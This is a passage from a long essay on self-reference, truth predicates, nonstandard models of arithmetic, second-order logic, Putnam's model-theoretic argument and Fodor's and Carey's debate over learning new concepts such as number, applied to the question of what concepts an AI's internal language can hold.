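Demski tried to connect self-reference and probability four years before the 2013 paper. He first thought that a probability theory with self-referential sentences must be as inconsistent as a naive theory of truth, and he posted his argument as a joke paradox. Matthias Heger replied that probability theory has no counterpart to the condition T("φ") ↔ φ, since "if X, then P(X) = 1" isn't a law of probability. Demski (2009) developed this into a proposal in a mailing-list post titled *self-referential probability theory*. He wrote that a rational system cannot fully understand itself, but that it can learn about itself and becomes a different system by doing so.

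A system that reasons in arithmetic might notice that none of its arithmetical conclusions has ever turned out wrong. It could explain this by adopting a new concept, truth in arithmetic, and the hypothesis that its conclusions are true. It would then understand the system it had been before, but it would lack a concept of truth for its new, larger language. By repeating this step, it would climb Tarski's hierarchy without ever understanding its present self.

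Demski said the idea needed formalizing. In standard probability theory, a system that is certain of its axioms is also certain of everything that follows from them, so no mathematical fact could be surprising or need explaining. He wanted to give the axioms a probability below 1 but had no satisfactory rule for updating on them. Logical induction later supplied a rule that lets a system be uncertain about theorems at first and learn them later. Yudkowsky had also pointed out to him that any computable method will sometimes become almost certain that a program runs forever when in fact it stops. Demski thought people were in the same position, since they believe set theory is consistent largely because nobody has found a contradiction in a long time, and he doubted that they should stop drawing such conclusions.

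In 2010 he withdrew the worry altogether, in a message that *Truth and AI* reproduces. He argued that stronger languages allow faster reasoning and shorter notation, so most AI systems would see the benefit of moving up the hierarchy. A system that could not endorse the move in its original logic might make it implicitly, through its procedures. In the worst case, it could alter itself from outside or build a successor. He gave existing projects such as OpenCog and NARS a tentative "thumbs up", at least on logical completeness.

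Gödel observed in 1936 that a stronger system can deliver the promised speed, proving some of the same theorems in a tiny fraction of the steps. A truth predicate can also yield new theorems. If we add a truth predicate for arithmetic, with suitable rules, to the usual axioms, we can prove that every theorem of the original system is true and that the original system is therefore consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the original system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

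By 2012 Demski doubted that systems would recognize such benefits. His example was the planner that never learns to use a stack, and he concluded that reasonable systems may reject obvious improvements "due to lack of imagination". The example applies only partly to a system without a truth predicate. The planner's model cannot predict the benefits of using the stack, but the system can still try a stronger logic and count how many theorems it proves per hour.

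The machine will have more difficulty trusting stronger systems. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable here, then φ" can already prove φ, so it cannot show in general that its own proofs are reliable, let alone those of a stronger system. As Yudkowsky described, an AI that builds only successors whose reasoning it can prove sound would therefore have to give each generation a weaker logic than the one before. So Demski's 2010 optimism holds for systems that accept a good track record as evidence, and his 2012 doubt holds for systems that require proof.

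### Whether people have the same gap

Demski's first premise covers only concepts that humans can learn, so it doesn't cover a gap that people share. English speakers apply "true" to any English sentence, including sentences about truth, but their concept of truth must be partial, inconsistent or divided into levels that they don't notice. If English followed classical logic and "'φ' is true if and only if φ" held for all its sentences, the liar sentence would make it inconsistent. A machine could have a concept of truth like this too, and Kripke's construction is one model of such a concept.

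A person may still be ahead of a particular machine. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine can equal the human mind, because for any consistent machine that does arithmetic, a person can recognise a true sentence that the machine cannot prove. The usual reply is that the person can do this only by assuming the machine is consistent, and the machine can assume this too if it may add axioms. The person can then find a new sentence, and the machine can add another axiom. Similarly, people can define truth for the machine's language while the machine cannot, but they lose this advantage when the machine adds a truth predicate for that language. A commenter in the forum thread *Tarski’s truth sentences and MIRI’s AI* noted that humans invent new languages without already having a richer one. If so, people have no complete language for a machine to match.

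A machine that could never extend its language would be worse than people at some things, though perhaps not many. If it reasoned in set theory, it could define truth for arithmetic and do almost all of known mathematics. It would do worse than people on questions about truth in set theory as a whole, which matter mainly to some logicians and philosophers.

If human language and the machine's language are both classical and can describe each other's sentences, at most one can define truth for the other, and neither can if they are equally strong. If each could define truth for all the other's sentences, the machine's language could also define truth for its own, by counting φ as true exactly when the human sentence "'φ' is true in the machine's language" is true. Tarski's theorem rules this out.

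In a footnote to *Infinitesimally False*, Demski worries about what the theorem means for interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI is thinking. Taken naively, it suggests that people can interpret an AI only if its language is weaker than theirs. But an interpreter usually wants to know what one thought means, which doesn't require defining truth for every sentence the AI could form.

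## The concept of a finite number

People seem to have a clear concept of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the numbers one can reach from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. The concepts of halting and proof depend on it, since a program halts if it stops after finitely many steps and a proof is a finite series of sentences. Yet no axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of modern mathematics, describe the natural numbers and nothing else. People may be no better off than a machine in dealing with truth in their own language, but it seems that every schoolchild has a concept of "finite" that a machine reasoning in first-order logic lacks.

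### A number larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest

First-order logic has names and variables for things, symbols for properties and relations, connectives such as "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every thing" and "there is a thing". One can use it to write "for every number there is a larger number" but not "for every property", because it generalises only over things.

A model of some axioms is a collection of things, with an interpretation of the symbols, that makes all the axioms true. The natural numbers are a model of the usual first-order axioms of arithmetic, and logicians use the compactness theorem to show that there are others. By this theorem, a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which implies that a set of first-order sentences has a model unless one can derive a contradiction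 from it. A derivation uses only finitely many sentences, so if the whole set led to a contradiction, some finite subset would too, and that subset would have no model.

We can start with any first-order axioms that are true of the natural numbers and add a new name, c, with an endless list of sentences: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. Every finite selection from this enlarged set has a model. For example, if the largest number in the selection is a million, the natural numbers are a model when c names a million and one. By compactness, the whole set has a model. All the original axioms are true in it, and it contains a "number" c that is larger than every number one could reach by counting from 0.

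Logicians call such a model nonstandard. Under the usual axioms, c has neighbours c + 1 and c − 1, and counting down from c never reaches 0. Either c or c + 1 is even, and half of that even number is also a number that counting up from 0 never reaches.

Adding a symbol F for "finite" and an axiom that every number is F does not exclude c, because the same argument applies to the enlarged language. The natural numbers still satisfy every finite selection of sentences, so there is a model in which the axiom is true and F applies to c.

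In 2008 Demski argued on his blog that this shortcoming is slightly worse than the one Gödel's incompleteness theorem describes. That theorem concerns truths that a system's axioms do not prove. Even a machine given all of those truths could not exclude c, because the set of *all* true first-order sentences of arithmetic also has a nonstandard model. Demski thought that the concepts "Turing machine", "connectedness" and "logic" had the same problem.

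He suggested that people can reason about such things because they draw fallible conclusions and correct them later. A program that may revise its answers can settle on the right answer to any question about whether another program halts, by answering "no" and switching to "yes" if the other program halts. This would help with the truths that Gödel's theorem puts out of reach, but not with c, since even the full set of truths does not exclude c. The proposal also presupposes the concept of a finite number, because a program settles on an answer if it stops changing it after finitely many steps.

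### Skolem's paradox

The same difficulty first arose with sets. A set is countable if one can pair each of its members with a different natural number, and Cantor proved that the set of real numbers is not countable. But the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that a first-order theory with an infinite model also has a countable one. The question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem’s Paradox* is how a countable model can satisfy axioms that prove that uncountable sets exist.

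Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. In a countable model, "the real numbers are uncountable" means only that the model contains no pairing between its real numbers and its natural numbers. Such a pairing exists outside the model. The axioms are therefore true in the model, though they don't express what a mathematician means by "uncountable". Skolem concluded that set-theoretical notions, even "finite" and "infinite", are relative to a model. *Reflections on Skolem's Relativity of Set-Theoretical Concepts* (Janè, 2001) says that by 1958 he had extended this view to all mathematical notions.

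### Second-order logic and its price

Second-order logic adds the phrase "for every property". This allows a single axiom of induction: for every property, if 0 has it, and if whenever a number has it so does its successor, then every number has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) shows that if we add the axioms that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, every model has the same structure as the natural numbers.

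The axiom excludes c because it covers the property of being reachable from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. Zero has this property, and if a number has it, so does the next. So every number has it, and c would not. First-order arithmetic can only approximate the axiom with an infinite list of instances, one for each formula in the language, and no formula expresses reachability in every model.

The drawback of second-order logic is that no program can list all its valid sentences, meaning those true under every interpretation. Because the second-order axioms of arithmetic are true of only one structure, a sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when "if the axioms hold, then so does this sentence" is valid. A program that listed every valid sentence would eventually list this conditional for either the sentence or its negation. We could then answer any question in arithmetic by waiting, including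 whether a given program halts, but Turing proved that no program can answer that question in every case. In first-order logic, by contrast, a program can list everything that follows from a set of axioms if it can list the axioms.

Some questions about second-order logic also depend on open questions in set theory, which is why the philosopher W. V. Quine called it "set theory in sheep's clothing". For example, the continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The accepted axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it, yet there is a second-order sentence that has a model if and only if the hypothesis is true.

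### One program with two readings

Suppose an engineer wants a machine to have the concept of a finite number, so she writes a program that reasons with the second-order induction axiom. The program has to work by rules, and its rules for "every property" are like those for "every number", plus a principle that any condition one can write down defines a property.

A second engineer writes a program in first-order logic about two types of thing, numbers and collections of numbers. His axioms include induction for every collection and the principle that any condition one can write down defines a collection. His program derives exactly the same sentences as the first engineer's, and the two could be identical except for their comments.

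The second engineer's theory is first-order, so compactness applies and the theory has models that contain c. These models lack the collection of just 0, 1, 2 and so on, so induction can hold for every collection they do contain. Logicians call them Henkin models, after Leon Henkin, who proved in 1950 that the rules of second-order logic yield exactly the sentences that are true in all such models.

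The first engineer cannot express as an axiom that no collection is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no second-order sentence is true in all and only the models where nothing is missing. The obvious candidate, "for every collection there is a property that applies to exactly its members", is trivially true whatever is missing, because "every collection" and "a property" range over the same things in her language.

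So neither the program's behaviour nor its code settles whether it has the concept of a finite number. The hidden Markov learner's inability to count showed when it mispaired brackets. But no test could distinguish a program that had the concept of a finite number from one that lacked it, so the supposed lack cannot by itself put the program below human level on any task.

### Which logic should an AI use?

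In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* (2013), one speaker wants an AI to think in second-order logic because he thinks the choice of logic affects what the AI should expect to happen in the physical world. He imagines a machine that searches for a contradiction in first-order arithmetic and stops if it finds one. First-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so if it is consistent, it has nonstandard models in which the machine stops after a number of steps greater than any ordinary finite number. He doesn't expect to see this, since he believes that every moment is finitely many steps from the start.

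The other speaker, a sceptic, replies that first-order set theory proves arithmetic consistent and so makes the same prediction. The first speaker then imagines a machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory. Ruling out such a contradiction would take a still stronger theory. He concludes that people assume from the outset that only ordinary moments exist, whichever theory they use.

That may be a fair description of how people think, but the AI gains little from it. If the machine does not stop within a particular number of steps, first-order arithmetic can already prove that it doesn't, but the AI cannot prove the general statement that the machine never stops. A commenter also asked why physical time should follow the standard numbers, since we have seen only finitely many moments and those are the same in every model.

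The first speaker also argues that the second-order axiom makes induction easier to learn. First-order induction is an infinite list of axioms, and a learner that treated each as a separate fact would need separate evidence for each. A learner with the second-order axiom could adopt one short hypothesis that explains them all. The sceptic answers that a learner can give some prior probability to an infinite list if a program can generate it, and a few lines of code can generate this one. Another commenter points out that one version of set theory is first-order and still has induction as a single axiom. If the second-order axiom has an advantage here, it is the kind McCarthy cared about, a simple expression for a useful idea. The argument does not show that second-order rules let a machine express anything more.

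By the end, the two speakers nearly agree. The sceptic suggests that "second-order logic is how first-order set theory feels from the inside", and the first speaker admits that he doesn't know how to make an AI reason the way he has described.

The commenters disagreed about what a designer should do. One recommended the most expressive logic available, because an AI could then encode other logics in it and treat them as hypotheses about the world. Another thought the dialogue had confused the language an AI reasons in with the language that best describes the world. He argued that an AI might find first-order logic more practical and still conclude from the evidence that the world has a second-order structure. He added that even a species that could not think in second-order terms should want to believe that the universe was beyond its conception if that was the case.

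The second commenter is right that a convenient language doesn't have to match the world. But the AI needs a way to express the hypothesis that the world has a second-order structure, and any encoding it uses will again be symbols and rules with two readings. A designer can still choose between logics on practical grounds, such as which theorems a program can prove and how quickly.

### Putnam's doubt about human speakers

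So far the human concept has served as the standard. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) argued that the same doubt applies to people. He asked what could give a person's words their meaning if her understanding of them consists in how she uses them. Her use includes the statements she accepts, which Putnam called theoretical constraints, and how she applies words to what she observes and measures, which he called operational constraints.

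Suppose we write down everything she believes as a first-order theory and add the result of every measurement that anyone will ever make. The theory still has unintended models. The compactness argument applies to it too, and gives a model in which all her beliefs and all the measurements are correct and her word "number" also covers c. In Putnam's main mathematical example, by contrast, the natural numbers stay standard and the models differ over which sets exist.

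Putnam applied this to the language of thought, or "mentalese". If the brain is a computer that understands mentalese only by having a program for using it, that program deals only with what is inside the computer. Nothing in the program ties a symbol to one set of outside things rather than another. The problem extends beyond mathematics. One could interpret "cat" as referring to dogs and reinterpret all the other words so that all the same sentences remained true.

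Someone who accepts the language of thought hypothesis thus faces the engineers' problem with her own mind. If she insists that by "every property" she means *every* property, Putnam answers that her use of the phrase also fits the Henkin models. To rule them out, she would need a special power to grasp second-order notions. Putnam saw no scientific account of such a power, and he asked what neural process could be the perception of a mathematical object.

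### Replies to Putnam

Many philosophers replied that words refer to things through causes. "Cat" refers to cats because cats, and not dogs, have usually caused people to use it. Putnam objected that this is "just adding more theory", since an unintended model will reinterpret the word "causes" along with the rest. The causal theorist can answer that the causal connections themselves fix what a word refers to, whether or not anyone has described them. I think she has the better argument about cats, but it offers little help with numbers, which don't cause anything.

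David Lewis gave a different reply in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). In van Fraassen's summary, from a 1997 paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, classes of things are real, and some are natural while others are arbitrary. A correct interpretation has to favour the natural ones. The class of cats is therefore a better candidate than a class contrived to make the sentences true. One could argue that the standard numbers are likewise the most natural structure that fits our use of "number", since every nonstandard model begins with a copy of them and then adds more. But on this view naturalness is a feature of the world, so it would favour the same interpretation of a machine's symbols as of ours.

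The way people do arithmetic might also exclude c. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no program can carry out addition in a countable nonstandard model of the usual axioms. People can add any two numbers by following a fixed procedure, so perhaps their numbers must be the standard ones. A sceptic will reply that "a program can carry it out" means that the program finishes after finitely many steps, which uses the disputed concept. But the sceptic needs the concept too, because the compactness theorem is about every *finite* selection of sentences, and nobody could follow the argument for c without some grasp of what "finite" means.

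Putnam's own solution was to deny that a language people fully know how to use could still lack an interpretation. He wrote, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On his view, understanding a language means having mastered the procedures for verifying its sentences, and someone who has mastered them can simply say that "cat" refers to cats. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017) places the paper in his turn away from "metaphysical" realism, which began in 1976. Metaphysical realists hold that even an ideal theory might be false, and many of them would think his solution gives up too much. If he is right, though, a machine that had mastered the same procedures would understand "finite" as well as a person does.

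### Can a person show that she has more?

Suppose a person suspects that a program's numbers include something like c. If the two share a language, and each accepts induction for any property that either can express, she can prove that the program's numbers have the same structure as hers. She pairs her 0 with the program's 0, and whenever two numbers form a pair, she pairs their successors. Her 0 has a partner, and if one of her numbers has a partner, so does the next. By induction, all her numbers have partners. The same reasoning shows that all the program's numbers have partners among hers. An outsider might still find something like c in both systems, but the person cannot consistently claim that only the program's numbers include it.

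The proof would fail for a program that accepted only a fixed list of induction axioms in its original vocabulary. People, by contrast, seem willing to use induction with a new word as soon as they learn it, provided it applies clearly to numbers. This difference affects performance. For example, a truth predicate makes a consistency proof possible, but that proof applies induction to formulas containing the new predicate, so the restricted program cannot carry it out. A designer can remove the restriction by writing induction as a rule that also covers vocabulary the program acquires later, and the rule can be first-order at every stage.

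Once the program has such a rule, it is hard to find evidence that people have the concept and the program doesn't. Some people even deny having it. Ultrafinitists, a small minority in the philosophy of mathematics, doubt that 2¹⁰⁰ is a number because nobody could count that far. Most of us are confident that we know what "finite" means, but a program could print the same claim. If our use of the word fixes its meaning, the program can use it the same way, and if the naturalness of the standard numbers fixes it, that applies equally to the program's symbols. Someone who maintains that only people have the concept would have to credit them with a direct grasp of the numbers that no program could have. The fact that the program's axioms have a nonstandard model is not evidence of such a grasp, because any axioms a person could write down have one too.

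## A child who learns number

A child who cannot hand over three biscuits when asked at age two may understand what a finite number is by the time she is at school. She seems to have learned a new concept in between. If people can do this, perhaps a machine can fill the gaps in its internal language by learning, and its designers need not worry much about the language it starts with. Jerry Fodor, who launched the modern debate about the language of thought, argued that nobody can learn a new concept in this way. Psychologists have tested his argument most thoroughly on children who are learning to count.

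### Three versions of Fodor's argument

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they already have. Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them against experience.
2. A learner can only test hypotheses that it can already express.
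3. If the right hypothesis combines concepts the learner has, then the learner could express the new concept all along.
4. If the new concept is a primitive, no combination of the learner's concepts expresses it, so the learner can never form the right hypothesis.
5. Therefore, learning never increases expressive power.

The card program fits this description. To discover that a dax is anything SMALL OR RED, it has to try the expression SMALL OR RED, which it could build before it saw any cards. It learned which of its 256 concepts the word "dax" stood for. Fodor called this "belief fixation" and denied that it was concept learning. The program can never try "the same colour as the last one", so it can never learn that concept.

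Fodor accepted that people might get a new primitive in some other way, such as from a blow to the head or brain surgery. He did not count this as learning, because experience has to be evidence for what a person learns from it, and a blow to the head is not evidence for anything. Hypothesis testing was the only process he could see that connected evidence and concept in the right way.

The 1975 argument leaves open how many concepts are primitive. If a few dozen were enough to define all the rest, the argument would imply only that children are born with those few dozen. In a 1981 essay, "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy", Fodor argued that the definitions don't exist. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists had tried to define ordinary words in simpler terms, and he thought they had nearly always failed, except with terms such as "prime number" that somebody had introduced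 by definition. Replacing definitions with typical examples did not help, because a typical brown thing and a typical cow do not combine into a typical brown cow. Fodor concluded that nearly every concept with its own word, including CARBURETTOR, is primitive and therefore innate, since primitive concepts can't be learned. Experience can "trigger" such a concept, but only by causing it, without giving a reason for it. At the end of the essay, Fodor wrote that he didn't expect readers to be convinced and was not convinced himself.

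In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor dropped the claim about definitions and argued that people cannot learn even compound concepts. To learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by testing hypotheses, a learner has to consider the hypothesis that the concept applies to things that are green or triangular. But anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept. In 1981 he had left room for such learning, because a compound might at first be available only for testing hypotheses and become available to memory and reasoning after the tests succeeded. He now suggested that people learn a stereotype by ordinary induction, after which the brain "locks" on to the matching property by a neurological process that is not learning.

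The 1975 version matters most for how general an AI's internal language must be. The 2008 version is largely about what counts as "learning", and the 1981 version depends on how many words have definitions.

### The consequence for a machine

If Fodor was right in 1975, a machine can never learn a concept that its initial language cannot express, so its designers have to get that language right at the start. This limit does hold for the card program and for the hidden Markov learner, whose training only chooses among settings that were there from the beginning.

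But a machine's performance depends on whether it can *acquire* a concept, not on whether the process counts as learning. Fodor's argument allows concepts to be added by something like brain surgery, as when a programmer adds LAST-WAS-RED to the card program. A machine could also change its own code at random and keep the changes that improved its score. Fodor could reply that this machine is still testing hypotheses, in the language of its code. That seems correct, but the limit is then set by gaps in the most general language in which the machine can change itself, and that language is Turing-universal if the machine can rewrite its code freely.

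The argument also assumes that the learner starts with some language. For a machine, the designers supply it. A separate question is how a physical system with no representations could come to have any. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the language of thought hypothesis and its main rivals all presuppose an answer.

### From "one" to "seven"

The psychologist Susan Carey accepts that Fodor's argument needs a detailed answer. Carey (2004) observed that one argument against radical changes in children's concepts was that nobody had described a learning mechanism that could produce them. She proposed such a mechanism, which she calls bootstrapping, and used the whole numbers as her main example.

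According to *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014), young children have three systems that carry some information about number, but none can represent exactly seven. The first represents roughly how many things there are. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between two quantities, so it can't distinguish 10 from 11. Rats and pigeons have it too. The second keeps track of individual objects in working memory, with one symbol for each. An infant can compare two small groups by pairing off their members, but she can hold at most three objects in mind and has no symbol for "three" itself. The third is the grammar of words such as "a", "some" and "all" and of plural endings. Some languages also have special forms for two or three things, but none has forms for much larger numbers.

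American middle-class children can recite the beginning of the counting list shortly after their second birthday, but they take another year and a half to two years to discover what it is for. At first they know what "one" means and take every other number word to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and sometimes "four". A child at the "two" stage gives one or two objects correctly but hands over a random handful when asked for three or five, even if she can recite the words up to six or beyond. Then, at about three and a half, she works out what all the remaining words on her list mean at once. She can now count out five or seven objects, and she knows that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

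Children seem to be at the same stage whichever task is used to test them. Carey reports that children who know only "one" and "two" on one task also know only those two on the others, though the tasks make very different demands.

Adults who have no counting list appear to have only the three early systems. Researchers found this among the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words, and among deaf people in numerate societies who had invented their own signs. The Pirahã can still match a large set exactly by putting down one object for each one they see. A person can therefore grow up without the concept "exactly seven", even though any normal child can learn it.

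### What bootstrapping adds

In Carey's account, the child first memorises the counting list as a string of sounds, which means no more to her than "a, b, c, d". Separately, she connects the first few words to stored models of small sets. The model for "two" might consist of two symbols, {j, k}, and she applies the word to any group whose members she can pair off with them. She then notices that when she counts a group of three, she ends on "three", the same word she would have used without counting. This leads her to line up the order of the words with the order of the sets, so that each word stands for one more object than the word before it. She extends this pattern to the rest of the words she knows.

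Carey concludes that "seven" is a new primitive. Its meaning comes from its place in the counting procedure, and the child does not define it from concepts she had as an infant. Much of the process is memorising and analogy, so Carey rejects Fodor's premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. Carey doesn't claim the child now has the full concept of a whole number. Children take about six more months to connect the counting words with their sense of rough quantity, and they conclude only later that there is no highest number.

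Animals can do parts of this. In one study, monkeys learned to choose the larger of two groups of dots and, on alternate days, the later of two symbols in an arbitrary list of 21. Larger groups and later symbols earned them more juice. When the experimenters first offered a choice between dots and a symbol, the monkeys picked whichever would bring more juice.

A grey parrot called Alex went further. His trainer, Irene Pepperberg, had taught him the words "one" to "six" for sets of objects, but not in order, and he had never learned to count. She then taught him the names of the written numerals 7 and 8 without showing him any sets of those sizes. He learned that 7 is a bigger number than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. When someone first asked him how many objects were in a group of seven, he gave the right word. When asked which colour had seven or eight blocks, he was right 11 times out of 12.

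Alex had no labelled examples of seven things to test a hypothesis against, and his training was compatible with "seven" meaning twenty. Carey takes this as evidence against Fodor's picture of learning. It is good evidence that an animal can reach a number concept without checking candidates against examples, but weaker evidence that Alex's expressive power increased, since he could hardly have guessed "one more than six" unless he could somehow represent one more.

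The psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues had raised the same difficulty about children. A child can infer that the next word on the list means one more object only if she can consider that possibility. Otherwise, why doesn't she conclude that the words start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one?

The philosopher Georges Rey generalized the point. He distinguished the concepts a person *possesses*, which she has the potential to use, from those that are *manifest*, which she can use now. He allowed that bootstrapping might explain how concepts become manifest, and so how a child's psychological use of number grows, but he held that her semantic power, the range of concepts definable from her innate primitives and logic, stays the same. Carey replied that this notion of possession is "unproblematic, but empty", because everyone agrees that children have the potential to acquire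 the concepts they eventually acquire, and a learning process can only work with concepts that are already manifest.

Carey's reply does not fully answer Rey's distinction, because what can be built from a child's starting materials is a real question, and she accepts that the answer could count against her view. Logicians can define the whole numbers using logic and the principle that two sets are equally large if their members pair off exactly. If infants have enough logic to construct such a definition, learning to count does not increase their expressive power. Nobody knows how much logic they have. Carey guesses that it is mostly implicit in the way infants process information, and that they can't use it to build definitions.

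### A program that learns the number words

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, wrote a program that goes through the child's stages by testing hypotheses, as Fodor said a learner must. It looks for a rule that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The program builds its rules from 15 primitives:

| Type | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Size tests | Does the set have exactly one member? Two? Three? |
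| Operations on sets | Pick out one member; remove some members; union; intersection |
| Logic | And; or; not; if … then … otherwise |
| The counting list | The next word; the previous word; are these the same word? |
| Recursion | Apply the whole rule again |

A child who knows only "one" would have the rule "if the set has one member, answer 'one'; otherwise, give no answer". The rule for a child who can count is "if the set has one member, answer 'one'; otherwise, remove a member, apply this whole rule to the rest, and answer with the next word on the list of number words". Given three ducks, this second rule removes one, then another, and answers "one" for the duck that remains. It then moves one word along the list for each duck it removed, ending at "three".

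Piantadosi and colleagues gave the program simulated data in which each set was paired with a number word. They took the frequency of each word from recordings of adults talking to children between 20 and 40 months old, in which "one" is by far the most common. In their main run, the word was correct 75 per cent of the time and otherwise chosen at random from the ten number words. The program was Bayesian and gave shorter rules a higher prior probability. A further penalty made rules that use recursion about 72 billion times less likely before the program saw any data.

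The program learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then all the remaining words together. After 200 examples, the recursive rule was its most probable hypothesis. The order results from a trade-off between simplicity and fit. A rule for "one" alone is short and covers the most frequent word. The program leaves the later words undefined because a wrong answer lowers a rule's probability more than no answer does. Under the main run's assumptions, a rule gives the word actually spoken a probability of 77.5 per cent if it predicts that word, 10 per cent if it makes no prediction, and 2.5 per cent if it predicts another word.

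The sudden leap also follows from these numbers. When a set of four or more objects appears with the right word, the odds of the recursive rule against the rule that stops at "three" improve by a factor of 7.75. When the word is wrong, the odds fall by a factor of four. If we ignore the difference in length between the two rules, overcoming the penalty takes about 20 such sets on average. Large sets are rare, so the program stays at "three" for some time. Once the recursive rule becomes the more probable one, the program learns all the remaining number words at once.

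Piantadosi and colleagues chose the size of the penalty, so the program doesn't explain why children make the leap when they do. The right pattern appeared with penalties spanning a factor of more than 10¹⁹, but with no penalty the program made the leap soon after learning "one". The order in which children go through the stages is better evidence for the model than the timing is.

The program also answers the objection from Rips and his colleagues. Its primitives can express a number system that starts again after five, and the program learned that system when given examples of it. Given ordinary examples, it did not learn that system, which was more complicated and less accurate. So the primitives did not force it to learn the whole numbers. Some children do consider systems that start again. One told an experimenter that the numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then back to zero.

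By Fodor's standard, the program learned no new concept, because it could express the recursive rule from the start. Piantadosi and colleagues agree that its expressive power did not change, but they say the new combination of primitives is what is novel. Their choice of primitives shows that expressive power may have little to do with what a learner does. The tests for two and three members are both redundant. The program could test for two, for example, by removing one member and checking whether exactly one is left. Removing both tests would not reduce what the language can express, but in the researchers' informal trials the program made the leap to the recursive rule earlier without them, because the rules for "two" and "three" became longer.

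Without recursion, each rule could perform only a fixed number of steps, so there would be a largest set it could name, just as the eight-state Markov learner had a maximum bracket depth. The primitive for "the next word" is also essential, and children get it by memorising the list. This rote learning tests no hypothesis about number, but it supplies part of the language in which the later hypotheses are written.

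Carey doubts that children learn this way. The program begins with explicit concepts of one, two and three, whereas she thinks children have to construct them. It also doesn't use what it learned about "one" to learn the later words, so in principle it could skip the early stages. Somebody also had to select the 15 relevant primitives. If the program had to search through combinations of everything a three-year-old knows, there would be vastly more hypotheses.

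The two accounts make different predictions about a child who knows "three" and gets no evidence about larger numbers. The program would never generalize beyond "three", because a rule that stops there would fit all its evidence. A child who reasons by analogy might generalize anyway. Keeping a child from hearing larger numbers would be unethical, as Piantadosi and colleagues point out, but researchers could give some children extra examples of larger numbers and see whether that helps.

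### No expressive power left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi answer Fodor's 1975 argument by distinguishing what people can express in principle from what they can express in practice. If human minds are Turing-universal and concepts are computations, as they argue, people can already express every concept in principle, and learning could not add any. Fodor's conclusion would then be true of people but would not limit them. It limits the card program because that program started with a weak language. In practice, limited memory restricts what people can express, and learning can extend it, because naming a compound concept lets them form longer combinations. Rule and Piantadosi count this as real concept learning.

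Their main evidence that the mind is universal is that people can use and reason about universal systems, but this evidence is weaker than they suggest. The part of a Turing machine that follows the rules is a finite-state device, and the machine is universal because this device has an unlimited tape. A person working through the rules on paper could be universal in the same way, whatever language she thinks in. She could also prove theorems about such machines in a logic that is not itself a programming language.

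Whether people have a universal internal language matters less for AI, because a designer can give a machine such a language. (The 2012 program did not have one, though according to the paper describing it, this would be easy to provide.) If concepts are computations, a machine with a universal language can already express every concept, setting aside the uncomputable ones raised by the aliens' box, so it has no gaps that Fodor's argument would make permanent.

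Rule and Piantadosi's second argument is against the 1981 claim that most concepts have no parts. They grant that attempts to define ordinary concepts in terms of other concepts have mostly failed. But a concept might consist of smaller computations that are not concepts, as a letter in a computer's memory consists of bits rather than simpler letters. These parts may have no names, which might explain why it is so hard to define "to paint" using words like "brush" and "surface". In some universal systems, every computation is a combination of one or two primitives, so any concept that is a computation *can* be described as having parts.

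It doesn't follow that the mind builds its concepts from those parts, and Rule and Piantadosi say only that it very likely does. They also admit that the argument doesn't answer Fodor's 2008 version, because that version applies to compound concepts as well.

### Possession in bits

Their answer to the 2008 version is that having a concept is a matter of degree. They illustrate this with four word processors that can display exactly the same texts but contain very different amounts of *The Hobbit*. They estimate that the book's text contains about 587,000 bits of information, nearly all of which the user has to supply if she types it on an ordinary keyboard. If the program has a separate, unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, she only has to press them in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so she supplies log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. With a button for each of about 4,850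 sentences, she supplies about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but that figure uses natural logarithms, which do not measure information in bits.) With one button for the whole book, she supplies almost nothing.

For a concept c, let T(c) be the total information needed to specify it and R(c) the information that a particular learner has to extract from its surroundings before it can represent c. Rule and Piantadosi define

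degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

If a learner has to be told everything, R(c) equals T(c) and the degree is zero. If its habits of thought lead it away from the concept, R(c) can be larger than T(c) and the degree is negative, as they suggest may happen when people learn relativity. On this measure, a representational gap means that R(c) is infinite, because no amount of information would enable the learner to represent the concept.

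Fodor's belief fixation now counts as acquiring a concept. Picking out a hypothesis that has probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so evidence that raises the probability lowers R(c). In the number program, the penalty on recursion alone initially added about 36 bits to the information needed to select the counting rule. After 200 examples, the most probable version of the rule had a probability of about 39 per cent, so 1.3 bits were enough to select it. The program could express the rule from the start, but the examples brought it much closer to acquiring the rule.

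The philosopher Michael Deigan had reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from the fact that many learning programs generate their hypotheses at random. Such a program may find a hypothesis once and then not again for a very long time. Deigan argued that the program has the concept only when it can reliably return to the hypothesis, which it can do after storing it under a label. On this view, a learner can test a hypothesis before it has the concept, so the argument from GREEN OR TRIANGULAR fails. Rule and Piantadosi's measure extends the idea to learners that don't rely on chance.

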